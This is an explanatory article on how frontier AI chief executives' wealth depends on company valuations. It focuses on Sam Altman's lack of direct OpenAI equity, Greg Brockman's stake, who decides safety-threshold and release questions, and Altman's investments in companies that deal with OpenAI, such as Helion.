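# Equity Stakes and Valuation-Linked Wealth of Frontier AI Chief Executives

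## How a company's valuation becomes a chief executive's wealth

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok; Meta; and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent, Alphabet. Some of their chief executives own large stakes and grow richer when investors value the company more highly, while others own very little.

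Chief executives also decide, or help decide, whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release. A delay can reduce a company's revenue and valuation, so a chief executive with a large stake may lose personal wealth by being cautious. How much depends on what they own and how much say they have in the decision.

### Shares, valuation and exposure

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An equity stake is the part of a company that a person owns through shares or rights to receive shares. The valuation is the price put on the whole company. For a listed company such as Meta or Alphabet, it is the number of shares times the share price, which the stock market sets every trading day. A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation usually comes from a funding round, in which investors buy new shares and the company multiplies the price they paid per share by the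 number of shares in existence.

Private valuations are less certain than they look, because a handful of investors set the price by buying a small fraction of the company. These investors often buy preferred shares, which give them a claim to their money back before founders and staff are paid if the company sells for a low price, so an ordinary share can be worth noticeably less than the headline valuation implies.

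Exposure is the number of dollars a person gains or loses when the valuation changes by a given percentage. Take an invented company worth $500 billion, with one billion shares at $500 each, and a leader who owns 20 million of them. The stake is 2% of the company and is worth $10 billion. If the valuation rises 10% and the number of shares stays the same, the leader gains

2% × $500 billion × 10% = $1 billion.

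A 10% rise in a company's valuation adds $1 billion to a chief executive's $10 billion stake, and a 10% fall subtracts the same amount. The percentage owned is a poor guide to this exposure without the valuation, since a 0.2% stake is worth $10 billion if the company is valued at $5 trillion.

The calculation changes when the company issues new shares, because each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company. This effect is called dilution. Suppose the valuation still rises 10%, to $550 billion, but the company also issues 50 million new shares to employees. Each share is then worth about $524 instead of $550. The leader's stake falls to about 1.9%, and the gain is about $476 million, less than half of what it would have been without the new shares.

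A funding round can raise a company's valuation without making its chief executive richer. If investors put $50 billion of cash into the $500 billion company at $500 a share, the valuation after the round is $550 billion, a 10% rise. But the company issued 100 million new shares to get the money and the price per share did not change, so the chief executive's stake is worth the same as before. Multiplying a founder's old percentage by the new valuation therefore overstates the gain, and the error is large when a company raises a very large sum.

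Analysts partly address this problem by stating a stake on a fully diluted basis, which counts every share that would exist if all options, stock units and convertible securities became shares. If the invented company owed its staff another 100 million shares, the leader's 2% stake would be about 1.8% on a fully diluted basis.

### Options, stock units and targets

Executives often hold stock units or options as well as shares. A stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the holder meets certain conditions. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Both normally vest, which means the holder earns them only by serving for a set period or meeting a target. An executive who resigns or loses the job usually forfeits any unvested awards, and so has a reason to stay.

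An option with a low strike price behaves much like a share. If the leader in the example held options on 20 million shares at a strike price of $50, each option would yield $450 if exercised today and $500 after a 10% rise, again a total gain of $1 billion. If the strike price were instead today's share price of $500, the leader would share in the gains without sharing equally in the losses. The options would yield nothing if exercised today and $1 billion after a 10% rise. After a 10% fall they would again yield nothing, but the leader would owe nothing, and until they expired the options would still have some value because the share price might recover.

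Some awards depend on the value of the whole company. Suppose a chief executive will receive 20 million shares only if the company reaches a market value of $600 billion. The table compares what this award, 20 million ordinary shares, and 20 million low-strike options would each yield immediately, excluding tax and dilution.

| Company's value | 20 million shares | 20 million options, strike price $50 | 20 million shares due at a $600 billion target |
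|---|---|---|---|
| $450 billion | $9 billion | $8 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
| $550 billion | $11 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| $600 billion | $12 billion | $11 billion | $12 billion |

A rise from $500 billion to $550 billion adds $1 billion to the first two holdings. It pays nothing under the third, though it makes the payout more likely. Reaching the target then pays $12 billion. A leader with such an award therefore has a much stronger financial reason to care about a delay when the company is valued at $590 billion than at $300 billion. Real awards often soften the jump by splitting the shares among several targets or by requiring the company to hold the value for some months.

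Valuation-linked wealth is the total value of everything a person owns or may receive whose worth changes with a company's valuation. It includes more than current shareholdings, and it can be large even for someone who owns no vested shares.

### Paper wealth and cash

The gains in the example are paper wealth, the value of a holding at the latest price, and become cash only when somebody buys the shares. Shareholders in a private company generally cannot sell when they like, and many wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. A stock market listing opens a wider market, but founders and employees usually agree not to sell for a lock-up period, often about six months. Even after that, a chief executive who sold a tenth of the company in a week would push the price down and alarm other investors. Tax also reduces the amount a seller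 keeps.

Even before selling, an owner can borrow against paper wealth, give it away or use it to buy another company. Paper wealth can also vanish before the owner sells, which matters when a leader weighs a quick release against the chance of a disaster that would ruin the firm.

A listing also brings disclosure, because the company first files a registration document, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings report holdings as beneficial ownership, a count of the shares a person can vote or sell. The count can include shares that belong to someone else, such as a family trust, and shares not yet issued, so it does not measure personal wealth.

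### Votes

A shareholder's control over a company can differ from their stake in its value. Many technology companies issue two classes of share with equal claims on the company's value but unequal votes. Suppose the invented company's billion shares consist of 900 million with one vote each and 100 million with ten votes each, and one founder holds all the ten-vote shares. The founder owns 10% of the value and casts about 53% of the votes, enough to elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive.

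A person may also have billions of dollars at stake but few votes, or a charity or trust with little of the economic value may choose the directors. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That status gives a board legal room to turn down profitable risks, but it doesn't reduce what an executive personally gains from taking them.

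### Safety frameworks and threshold judgments

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require before work continues. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the latest overhaul of Anthropic's framework, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea. Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability, set protections for each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

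OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one example of such rules, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It aims to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each area. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. At Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

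A threshold judgment is a decision about whether a model has reached a given capability threshold. OpenAI made one on September 1, 2026, announcing in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Such judgments cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A halt would cost far more. Test results inform the judgment, but people with authority have to weigh them and decide.

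### Who makes the final decision

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests and compile a report on the model's capabilities for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study. It then reviews a second report, on safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person's duties include "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks".

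The advisory group has less power than its place in the process might suggest. Leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

The board oversees the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. If necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but the chief executive's decision stands unless the board acts. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The four members it named did not include the chief executive.

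In May 2026, OpenAI added a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for the purposes of EU law, and otherwise refers readers back to the arrangements just described. At the time, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But by August, as Constantin reported, the company was rewriting the older framework, so the division of authority may change.

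Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying out the policy, together made the final decision on thresholds and release. Version 3.0 then replaced the whole text, and version 3.4, the edition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Anthropic's (2026) public change log, which runs to version 3.3 in its May 2026 edition, lists no transfer of the final decision to anyone else. That is weak evidence that the two executives still hold it, because the log describes the rewrite in a few lines.

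The log has more detail about outside scrutiny. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers let the trustees examine a decision but not veto a release.

The other three companies were less specific in their 2025 documents, though they may have revised them since. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had corporate governance bodies approve the response to a dangerous capability, and listed several internal safety councils as examples. It did not reserve the decision for the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who himself answers to Alphabet's management. Meta's framework of the same month left release decisions to "a leadership team" and did not specify the role of its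 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. xAI's August 2025 policy provided for a "risk owner" to work on each main area of danger, but did not specify who approves a model.

Formal roles matter less when the chief executive also controls the shareholder vote. A chief executive with that control can replace the directors and, through the new directors, the framework or the managers who apply it.

### What such a leader should own

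People who agree that these leaders hold unusual power over public safety disagree about what they should own. Some think they should hold no equity, so that no safety decision can make them richer or poorer. Defenders of founder control want the leader to have a controlling stake, because only a leader whom investors cannot dismiss is free to refuse them. Others would let leaders become very rich if they made a binding commitment to give most of their wealth to charity, which would leave them little to gain personally from a higher valuation. A fourth group wants the leader to be paid as an employee of a large, diversified company, with a salary and ordinary stock awards, so that the leader's wealth does not depend heavily on any single AI model.

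## The case for holding no equity, and Sam Altman's record at OpenAI

The argument for a leader owning no equity starts with the difficulty of threshold judgments. The evidence is often mixed, and a person with a financial stake in the answer can lean toward the profitable reading without noticing. If a chief executive owned 7% of OpenAI at its spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a delay that cut the valuation by 5% would cost that person about $3 billion. The loss would be personal and fairly quick, while the harm the delay might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers.

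Judges who own shares in a company normally step aside from its cases, without anyone having to prove they are corrupt. Outsiders cannot inspect a judge's motives, so this removes an obvious ground for suspicion in advance. A chief executive who declares a model safe asks for the same kind of trust, while much of the evidence stays inside the company.

The companies also write many of their own standards, so the same people can favour themselves both when they set a standard and when they decide whether a model meets it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it, looking for harms and "deciding also what the standards were going to be" before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

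The principle applies to whoever makes the judgment, who need not be the chief executive. A company can follow it either by giving the chief executive no equity or by letting the chief executive own shares and leaving the judgment to people who own none. OpenAI has tried a version of each.

### OpenAI's original rules

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so no one could hold equity in it. OpenAI (2015) argued that research "free from financial obligations" could focus better on benefiting people. The founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and they wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

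By March 2019 they had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. They created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit, which OpenAI (2019) described as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could receive returns up to a negotiated cap, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Investors below the cap had the same incentive as any shareholder, but those who had reached it would gain nothing from a further rise in the valuation.

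The company also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. The board had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Three members worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, then chairman and chief technology officer. All investors and employees of OpenAI LP signed an agreement that its charter came before their returns.

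These terms allowed insiders to become rich but were meant to keep their stakes from influencing the votes that mattered. However, a rule about directors' votes covers neither the executives who run the tests, recommend a release and choose which problems to bring to the board, nor a director who owns no shares today but hopes to receive some next year.

Altman chose to take no direct stake in the new company, though Brockman argued against it. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* quotes Brockman telling the New York Times' DealBook Summit, "I said to him he should take equity." Altman was beside him and did not dispute the account.

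### What Altman told the Senate

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that his pay covered his health insurance, and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman's pay was small for a chief executive. Fortune (2025) put his salary at $76,001, up from $73,546 in 2022.

The remark about equity was accurate for shares in his own name, but Altman also had an indirect interest. Fortune described a "quite insignificant" stake that he had held at one point through a venture fund backed by the investment firm Sequoia and associated with Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. In May 2026 he confirmed under oath that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)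 recounts. Fortune's wording suggests that the stake it described had ended, so either it had not or he had another one.

Altman was testifying in a lawsuit in which Musk accuses him and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, an exchange reported by Tech Brew and The Mendocino Voice. Altman's lawyers later complained in a brief that Molo's cross-examination had been "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

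The omission was real, though probably minor. Kennedy had asked about money in general, and Altman brought up equity himself, so a complete answer would have mentioned the fund. He has since called the interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" in an interview covered in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). In these accounts, neither he nor OpenAI gives the interest's dollar value. Even 0.01% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be about $85 million. That sum would be decisive for most people, but it would be less than 3% of Altman's fortune, which Forbes estimates at $3.1 billion.

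### The reported 7% grant

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a 7% stake for Altman as part of a plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI was then raising money at a $150 billion valuation. Altman addressed the reports at a staff meeting that week. He denied any plan for a "giant equity stake" and said "There are no current plans here," according to an employee's account first given to CNBC and relayed in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

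Board chair Bret Taylor's statement was less of a denial. He confirmed that the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission. He said they had made no decision and had not discussed specific figures, which would mean the board never discussed the 7%. Someone may have proposed that number in talks that never reached the directors, but there isn't enough public information to tell.

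The table shows what 7% would be worth at three valuations if the company had issued no new shares in between. The highest valuation is the least certain because it comes from a passing mention in a Romanian news article, HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*.

| OpenAI's valuation | Worth of a 7% stake | Gain or loss from a further 10% change |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion (September 2024) | $10.5 billion | $1.05 billion |
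| $852 billion (spring 2026) | about $60 billion | about $6 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $87.5 billion | $8.75 billion |

A real grant would have shrunk as a percentage of the company, because OpenAI sold many new shares over this period. Parameter, a small finance site, puts the spring 2026 funding round at $122 billion, which is included in the $852 billion valuation. Existing shareholders therefore owned $730 billion of the company after the round, and a 7% stake before it became about 6%, worth $51 billion. Earlier rounds would have reduced a 2024 grant further. Even so, at the undiluted 2024 figure, the grant would have been worth more than three times Altman's present fortune.

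### Two plans for restructuring

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take billions in equity. OpenAI published its restructuring proposal that December. Its central provision, quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, was that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have kept shares and run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education.

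OpenAI gave up that plan in May 2025 after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The replacement plan would keep the nonprofit in control, make it a large shareholder and remove the profit cap (OpenAI, 2025). Altman wrote to employees that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, and that OpenAI was now moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

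OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27% afterward, worth around $135 billion, as Fortune reported. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, which Quartz (2026) valued at roughly $130 billion at the time. Both figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion. Despite Altman's phrase about everyone having stock, OpenAI confirmed that he would get no stake in the restructured company, as Sophia reported for Reuters in *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*.

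The end of the cap changed the incentives of everyone who does own shares. An early investor whose return would once have stopped at 100 times the original investment now gains from every further rise. This matters most at very high valuations, which OpenAI would reach only if its models became extremely capable, when a bad release could also do the most damage. The attorneys general secured a partial substitute for the cap. According to Not For Private Gain, they recognised that the interests of shareholders and the public conflict over safety and security, and the mission must come first in those decisions. The group regretted that the requirement did not explicitly extend to other areas, such as lobbying.

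### Brockman's stake

Brockman's stake, disclosed at the trial, puts Altman's position in perspective. On May 4, 2026, Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* gives a wider range, from more than $20 billion to perhaps $30 billion. At the top of that range, he owns about 3.5% of the company, and a 10% fall in its valuation would cost him almost $3 billion.

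Brockman testified that he received a significant stake when OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019. Molo confronted him with a 2017 journal entry, which Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Molo asked why Brockman had not donated the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company after Musk left. He also testified that his financial interests still come second to the mission.

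The journal is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about money while the founders were arguing over the company's structure. It does not show that he ever pressed for an unsafe release, and the reports of his testimony describe no such episode.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 but still owns a stake that he estimated in court at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His case complicates the simple view of equity because he was one of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. If he already held his shares then, as seems likely for a founder, he acted against his own short-term financial interest.

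### The leaked ownership table

In April 2026 an investor, Sheel Mohnot, posted on X what looked like OpenAI's capitalisation table, the list of who owns how much of a company. According to Celebrity Net Worth, Altman's row gave both the percentage and the value as "TBD". Many people took this as a sign that an equity grant was coming.

The table is much weaker evidence than the testimony. Brockman gave his figure under oath in open court, and AP and Bloomberg both reported it. No court record or major news organisation appears to have authenticated the table, and the small sites that covered it disagree about what it contains. The VC Corner, an investors' newsletter, gives Altman's entry as "None/Pending". Parameter says the document seems to draw on public filings and private share sales, in which case an outsider could have assembled it.

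The percentages also cast doubt on the table. According to Parameter, it lists Microsoft at 26.79% and the Foundation at 25.8%, almost exactly what they held in October 2025, and multiplies those shares by the new $852 billion valuation. A $122 billion funding round should have diluted both by about a seventh, to roughly 23% and 22%, unless they acquired new shares. The compiler may have combined old percentages with the new valuation. "TBD" may likewise mean only that the compiler did not know what Altman would receive.

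Celebrity Net Worth's estimates warrant similar caution. The site credits Sutskever with $30 billion to $35 billion, more than four times the figure he gave in court.

### The prospect of a later grant

A person who owns no shares but expects to receive some later has valuation-linked wealth of a kind, though its size depends on the odds of receiving them. Suppose Altman held no shares but believed he had a one in four chance of receiving 7% of the company as ordinary shares. The expected value of that stake would be 1.75% of OpenAI, or about $15 billion at the spring 2026 valuation. A 10% fall in the valuation would reduce it by $1.5 billion, half of what Brockman would lose.

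The form of the grant changes this result. If the board promised a fixed dollar amount, the valuation on the day of the grant would not matter to him. If it gave him options with a strike price equal to that day's share price, he would profit only from later growth and would, if anything, prefer a low starting price. An award tied to a market-value target would give him the strongest reason to want a high valuation. Celebrity Net Worth speculates that the board will wait until the trial is over and then reward Altman for reaching a market value of perhaps $1 trillion. The company would need to grow by about 17% from $852 billion to reach that target, and a 7% award would then be worth $70 billion.

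Under any of these arrangements, Altman would have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who decide on the grant. That would not always favour speed, since a board that cared mainly about safety could make the grant conditional on caution. In 2024, however, the pressure for a grant came at least partly from investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman and chief financial officer Sarah Friar both told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake.

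No public evidence connects the hope of an equity grant to any decision, but the board's confirmed discussions in 2024 and Altman's later expressions of regret show that whether he will receive equity has been unsettled for years. His denial to staff covered only current plans, and Taylor did not rule out a grant. Holding no equity would be a far stronger safeguard if the chief executive had signed a binding promise never to accept any, because a hoped-for grant does not appear in disclosures and, under OpenAI's 2019 rules, would not have disqualified a director from voting.

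### Colleagues, investors and the Foundation

Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on a model, so keeping equity from him removes a large personal bias where it could do the most harm. He can delay a model without losing billions of dollars of his own, which counts against the argument that zero equity is meaningless.

He still faces pressure from almost everyone around him. WIRED reports that OpenAI's employees together hold about 25% of the shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, their stake is worth about $213 billion, so a delay that cut the valuation by a tenth would cost them about $21 billion. The chief executive relies on the tests they run and the reports they write, and they can leave for a competitor if they think caution is costing them too much. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees protested and he was back in five days. Loyalty may explain the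 protest as well as money does, but any later chief executive of OpenAI would know that the staff had in effect overruled the board.

Investors have influence over Altman regardless of what he owns, because OpenAI has to keep them willing to fund it. In his May 2025 letter, he wrote that making OpenAI's services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

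Even the Foundation benefits from a higher valuation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives its holdings at the end of 2025 as $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Taylor presented this as a strength of the restructuring, since the nonprofit's stake would grow with the company and fund the nonprofit's philanthropy. Unlike Brockman, the directors do not personally receive the gains, but a director may still feel that a cautious decision takes money away from good causes. That worry has had little practical basis so far, because the Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of its wealth.

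Money is also only one motive. A month after the Senate hearing, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that he had "enough money" but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, such as having an impact and the access that came with the job (Fortune, 2023). When Vanity Fair asked him in 2026 whether he did it for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true" and said he wanted the most interesting and most impactful job in the world. A leader with those motives may be as reluctant to fall behind a competitor as one with a large block of shares.

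### The complaint from investors

Business people usually make the opposite criticism. In *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024) write that in any other business, the answer to whether Altman would get a large stake would be "a definite yes". Equity makes a manager share in the losses from bad decisions. A chief executive without it loses little by spending on favourite projects, growing bored or neglecting the company. Shareholders also find it easier to predict what someone will do when that person's interests resemble their own.

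Altman has come to accept much of this. In the Vanity Fair interview, which the magazine recorded on September 11, 2026 and published on October 5, he called his decision to go without equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". He said that most people do not think about the world that way. He also said that there was nothing more he wanted to buy, and that he wished he had just taken the stock. At the DealBook Summit he said, "I should have listened to Greg."

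Altman's explanation deserves some weight because it fits what he and Friar told staff two years earlier. It is also convenient for him, since the board might still offer him shares. Having no equity had earned him goodwill in 2023, when a senator reacted with surprise and some sympathy. The trust he now believes he lost seems to be mainly that of people who expect a founder to want money and suspect a hidden motive when he doesn't seem to.

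Supporters of zero equity want much of what the investors complain about. They would like a leader who does not lose money alongside shareholders when the company turns down a profitable risk. In the same interview, Altman promised that OpenAI would put its mission first even as a listed company. When the interviewer asked about a falling share price, he answered, "Then it falls," and added that the company was prepared to increase its revenue more slowly than it could. This promise is easy for Altman to make because he has almost nothing invested, whereas Brockman would be putting his own $30 billion at risk.

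The complaint is stronger when a leader's money is in other businesses. Most of Altman's wealth comes from outside investments, some of them in companies that deal with OpenAI. A chief executive who owns part of a supplier but none of his own company could profit from a contract that hurts his company's shareholders. A large stake in OpenAI would at least make Altman share their loss.

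## Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he owns stakes in companies that supply it, buy from it or work with it, and OpenAI's decisions can make those stakes more valuable. A contract brings a company revenue. A partnership can raise its valuation before any money changes hands, because other investors will pay more for a business that OpenAI has chosen. If OpenAI buys shares in the company at a high price, the existing shareholders' stakes also gain value on paper.

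In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it would pay to use content from Reddit, the discussion site, in ChatGPT and other products. Reddit's shares rose 10%, which added $69 million to the stake held by Altman and entities he controls, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024).

### The portfolio and the loan

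Altman started his first venture fund, Hydrazine, with money from the 2012 sale of Loopt, his location-sharing company. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel was its largest outside investor, according to VnEconomy's *Sam Altman sở hữu 3,3 tỷ USD thế nào*. Hydrazine is now his family office, a private firm that manages a wealthy family's money. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman also had $434 million in funds at Apollo Projects, which backs ambitious long shots. He kept raising outside money while running OpenAI. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) revealed that the university committed that sum to a new fund of his in 2023.

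Altman estimates that he and his funds have invested in more than 400 companies. Jin and colleagues found that the holdings he controlled were worth at least $2.8 billion in early 2024. Some of that money may belong to outside investors in his funds, so the figure does not measure his personal wealth.

Altman has also borrowed to invest. He pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime bank, and used it to put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. Borrowing magnifies both gains and losses. If an investor with $1 billion of startup shares borrows $300 million to buy more, a 10% fall in share prices costs $130 million instead of $100 million, and the debt stays the same. Lenders can often demand repayment or more collateral when pledged shares lose value, and shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. Depending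 on the loan's terms, a slump in startup valuations could leave Altman short of cash as well as reduce his net worth.

### Which companies have dealt with OpenAI

The best evidence comes from the Musk trial. On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had held stakes. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives values for some of these stakes. The table adds details of the deals from GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that covered Altman's testimony.

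| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | about $1.65 billion | agreements on future power in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe (financial software) | $633 million | a deal, with no details in the Reuters report |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | a deal, with no details in the Reuters report |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | a $10 billion computing deal |
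| Reddit | none, having sold his stake | a $200 million data deal in 2024 |
| Lattice, Humane, Software Applications, Formation Bio | no figures in the Reuters report | on the court's list, with no details in the Reuters report |

The size of a company's contract with OpenAI is a poor guide to the value of Altman's stake in the company. Cerebras has by far the largest contract with a published price, but his stake there is tiny. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of a later Wall Street Journal investigation, claims that the stake's value rose more than sixfold in the following six months, which would still make it worth only about $20 million. Helion accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total value in the table, although OpenAI has never received power from it.

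Altman's conduct is harder to judge in the Reddit deal, because he took part in the negotiations while he owned a large stake in the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that he had not led the talks, but Molo accused him in court of leading them. Altman answered that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. He said that other people were in the room and that the board approved the final terms, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". The arrangement may have been sensible, but someone who has fully recused himself does not normally help negotiate.

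The court's list did not include some of Altman's other ventures. In summer 2025 he proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his husband had invested through Hydrazine. No purchase followed, though the two companies were still discussing a launch agreement in 2026. OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped start. He sits on its board, but his spokesperson said he owns no equity in it.

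### The Helion proposal

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from April 2026, describes Altman as a shareholder since 2014, though he testified that he first invested in 2015. He became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021, then his largest single investment. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, agreed to buy electricity from Helion starting in 2028. *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion* (Mollman, 2023) dates that agreement to May 2023.

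Altman was promoting Helion inside OpenAI by late 2022. He testified that he asked the board to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024. In January 2025 Helion announced a funding round that valued it at $5.4 billion. Altman joined the round and asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to join too. SoftBank was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, so it had a reason to please OpenAI's chief executive. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff.

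Helion had promised that in 2024 its newest machine would produce more electricity than it consumed. It missed that deadline and began to run short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion's next funding round, which Helion expected to reach $1 billion. The investment would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion, and the paper value of Altman's stake would have risen from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion.

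OpenAI employees who considered the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some avoided a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. However, neither Altman, in the testimony reported by Reuters and GeekWire, nor Helion, in its statement to GeekWire, disputed that he made the proposal.

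Altman had formally recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion. When Molo asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he could propose the investment and argue for it as long as someone else approved it. But many of the people assessing it worked for him and knew that he wanted the deal and would profit from it. Recusing himself only from the final decision did little to reduce the pressure on them to support it.

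OpenAI turned the investment down despite the pressure, but it signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams generate. Altman told the court that he knew of a second agreement, signed in March 2026, but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, writing on X that it was difficult to serve on both boards as the companies explored working together "at significant scale".

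Helion used its power contract with OpenAI to help persuade other investors. After OpenAI refused to invest, Helion cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Thrive Capital, another large investor in OpenAI, agreed to lead the round. In June 2026, Thrive's investment valued Helion at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at at least $4.1 billion, according to 新智元. If that figure is right, he gained about $2.5 billion on paper in six months. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from OpenAI's contract, because Thrive may also have been impressed by Helion's progress or its agreement with Microsoft.

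### What the board knew

The directors who removed Altman in November 2023 said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. His investments were part of the problem. Some of the directors felt he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to work out how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

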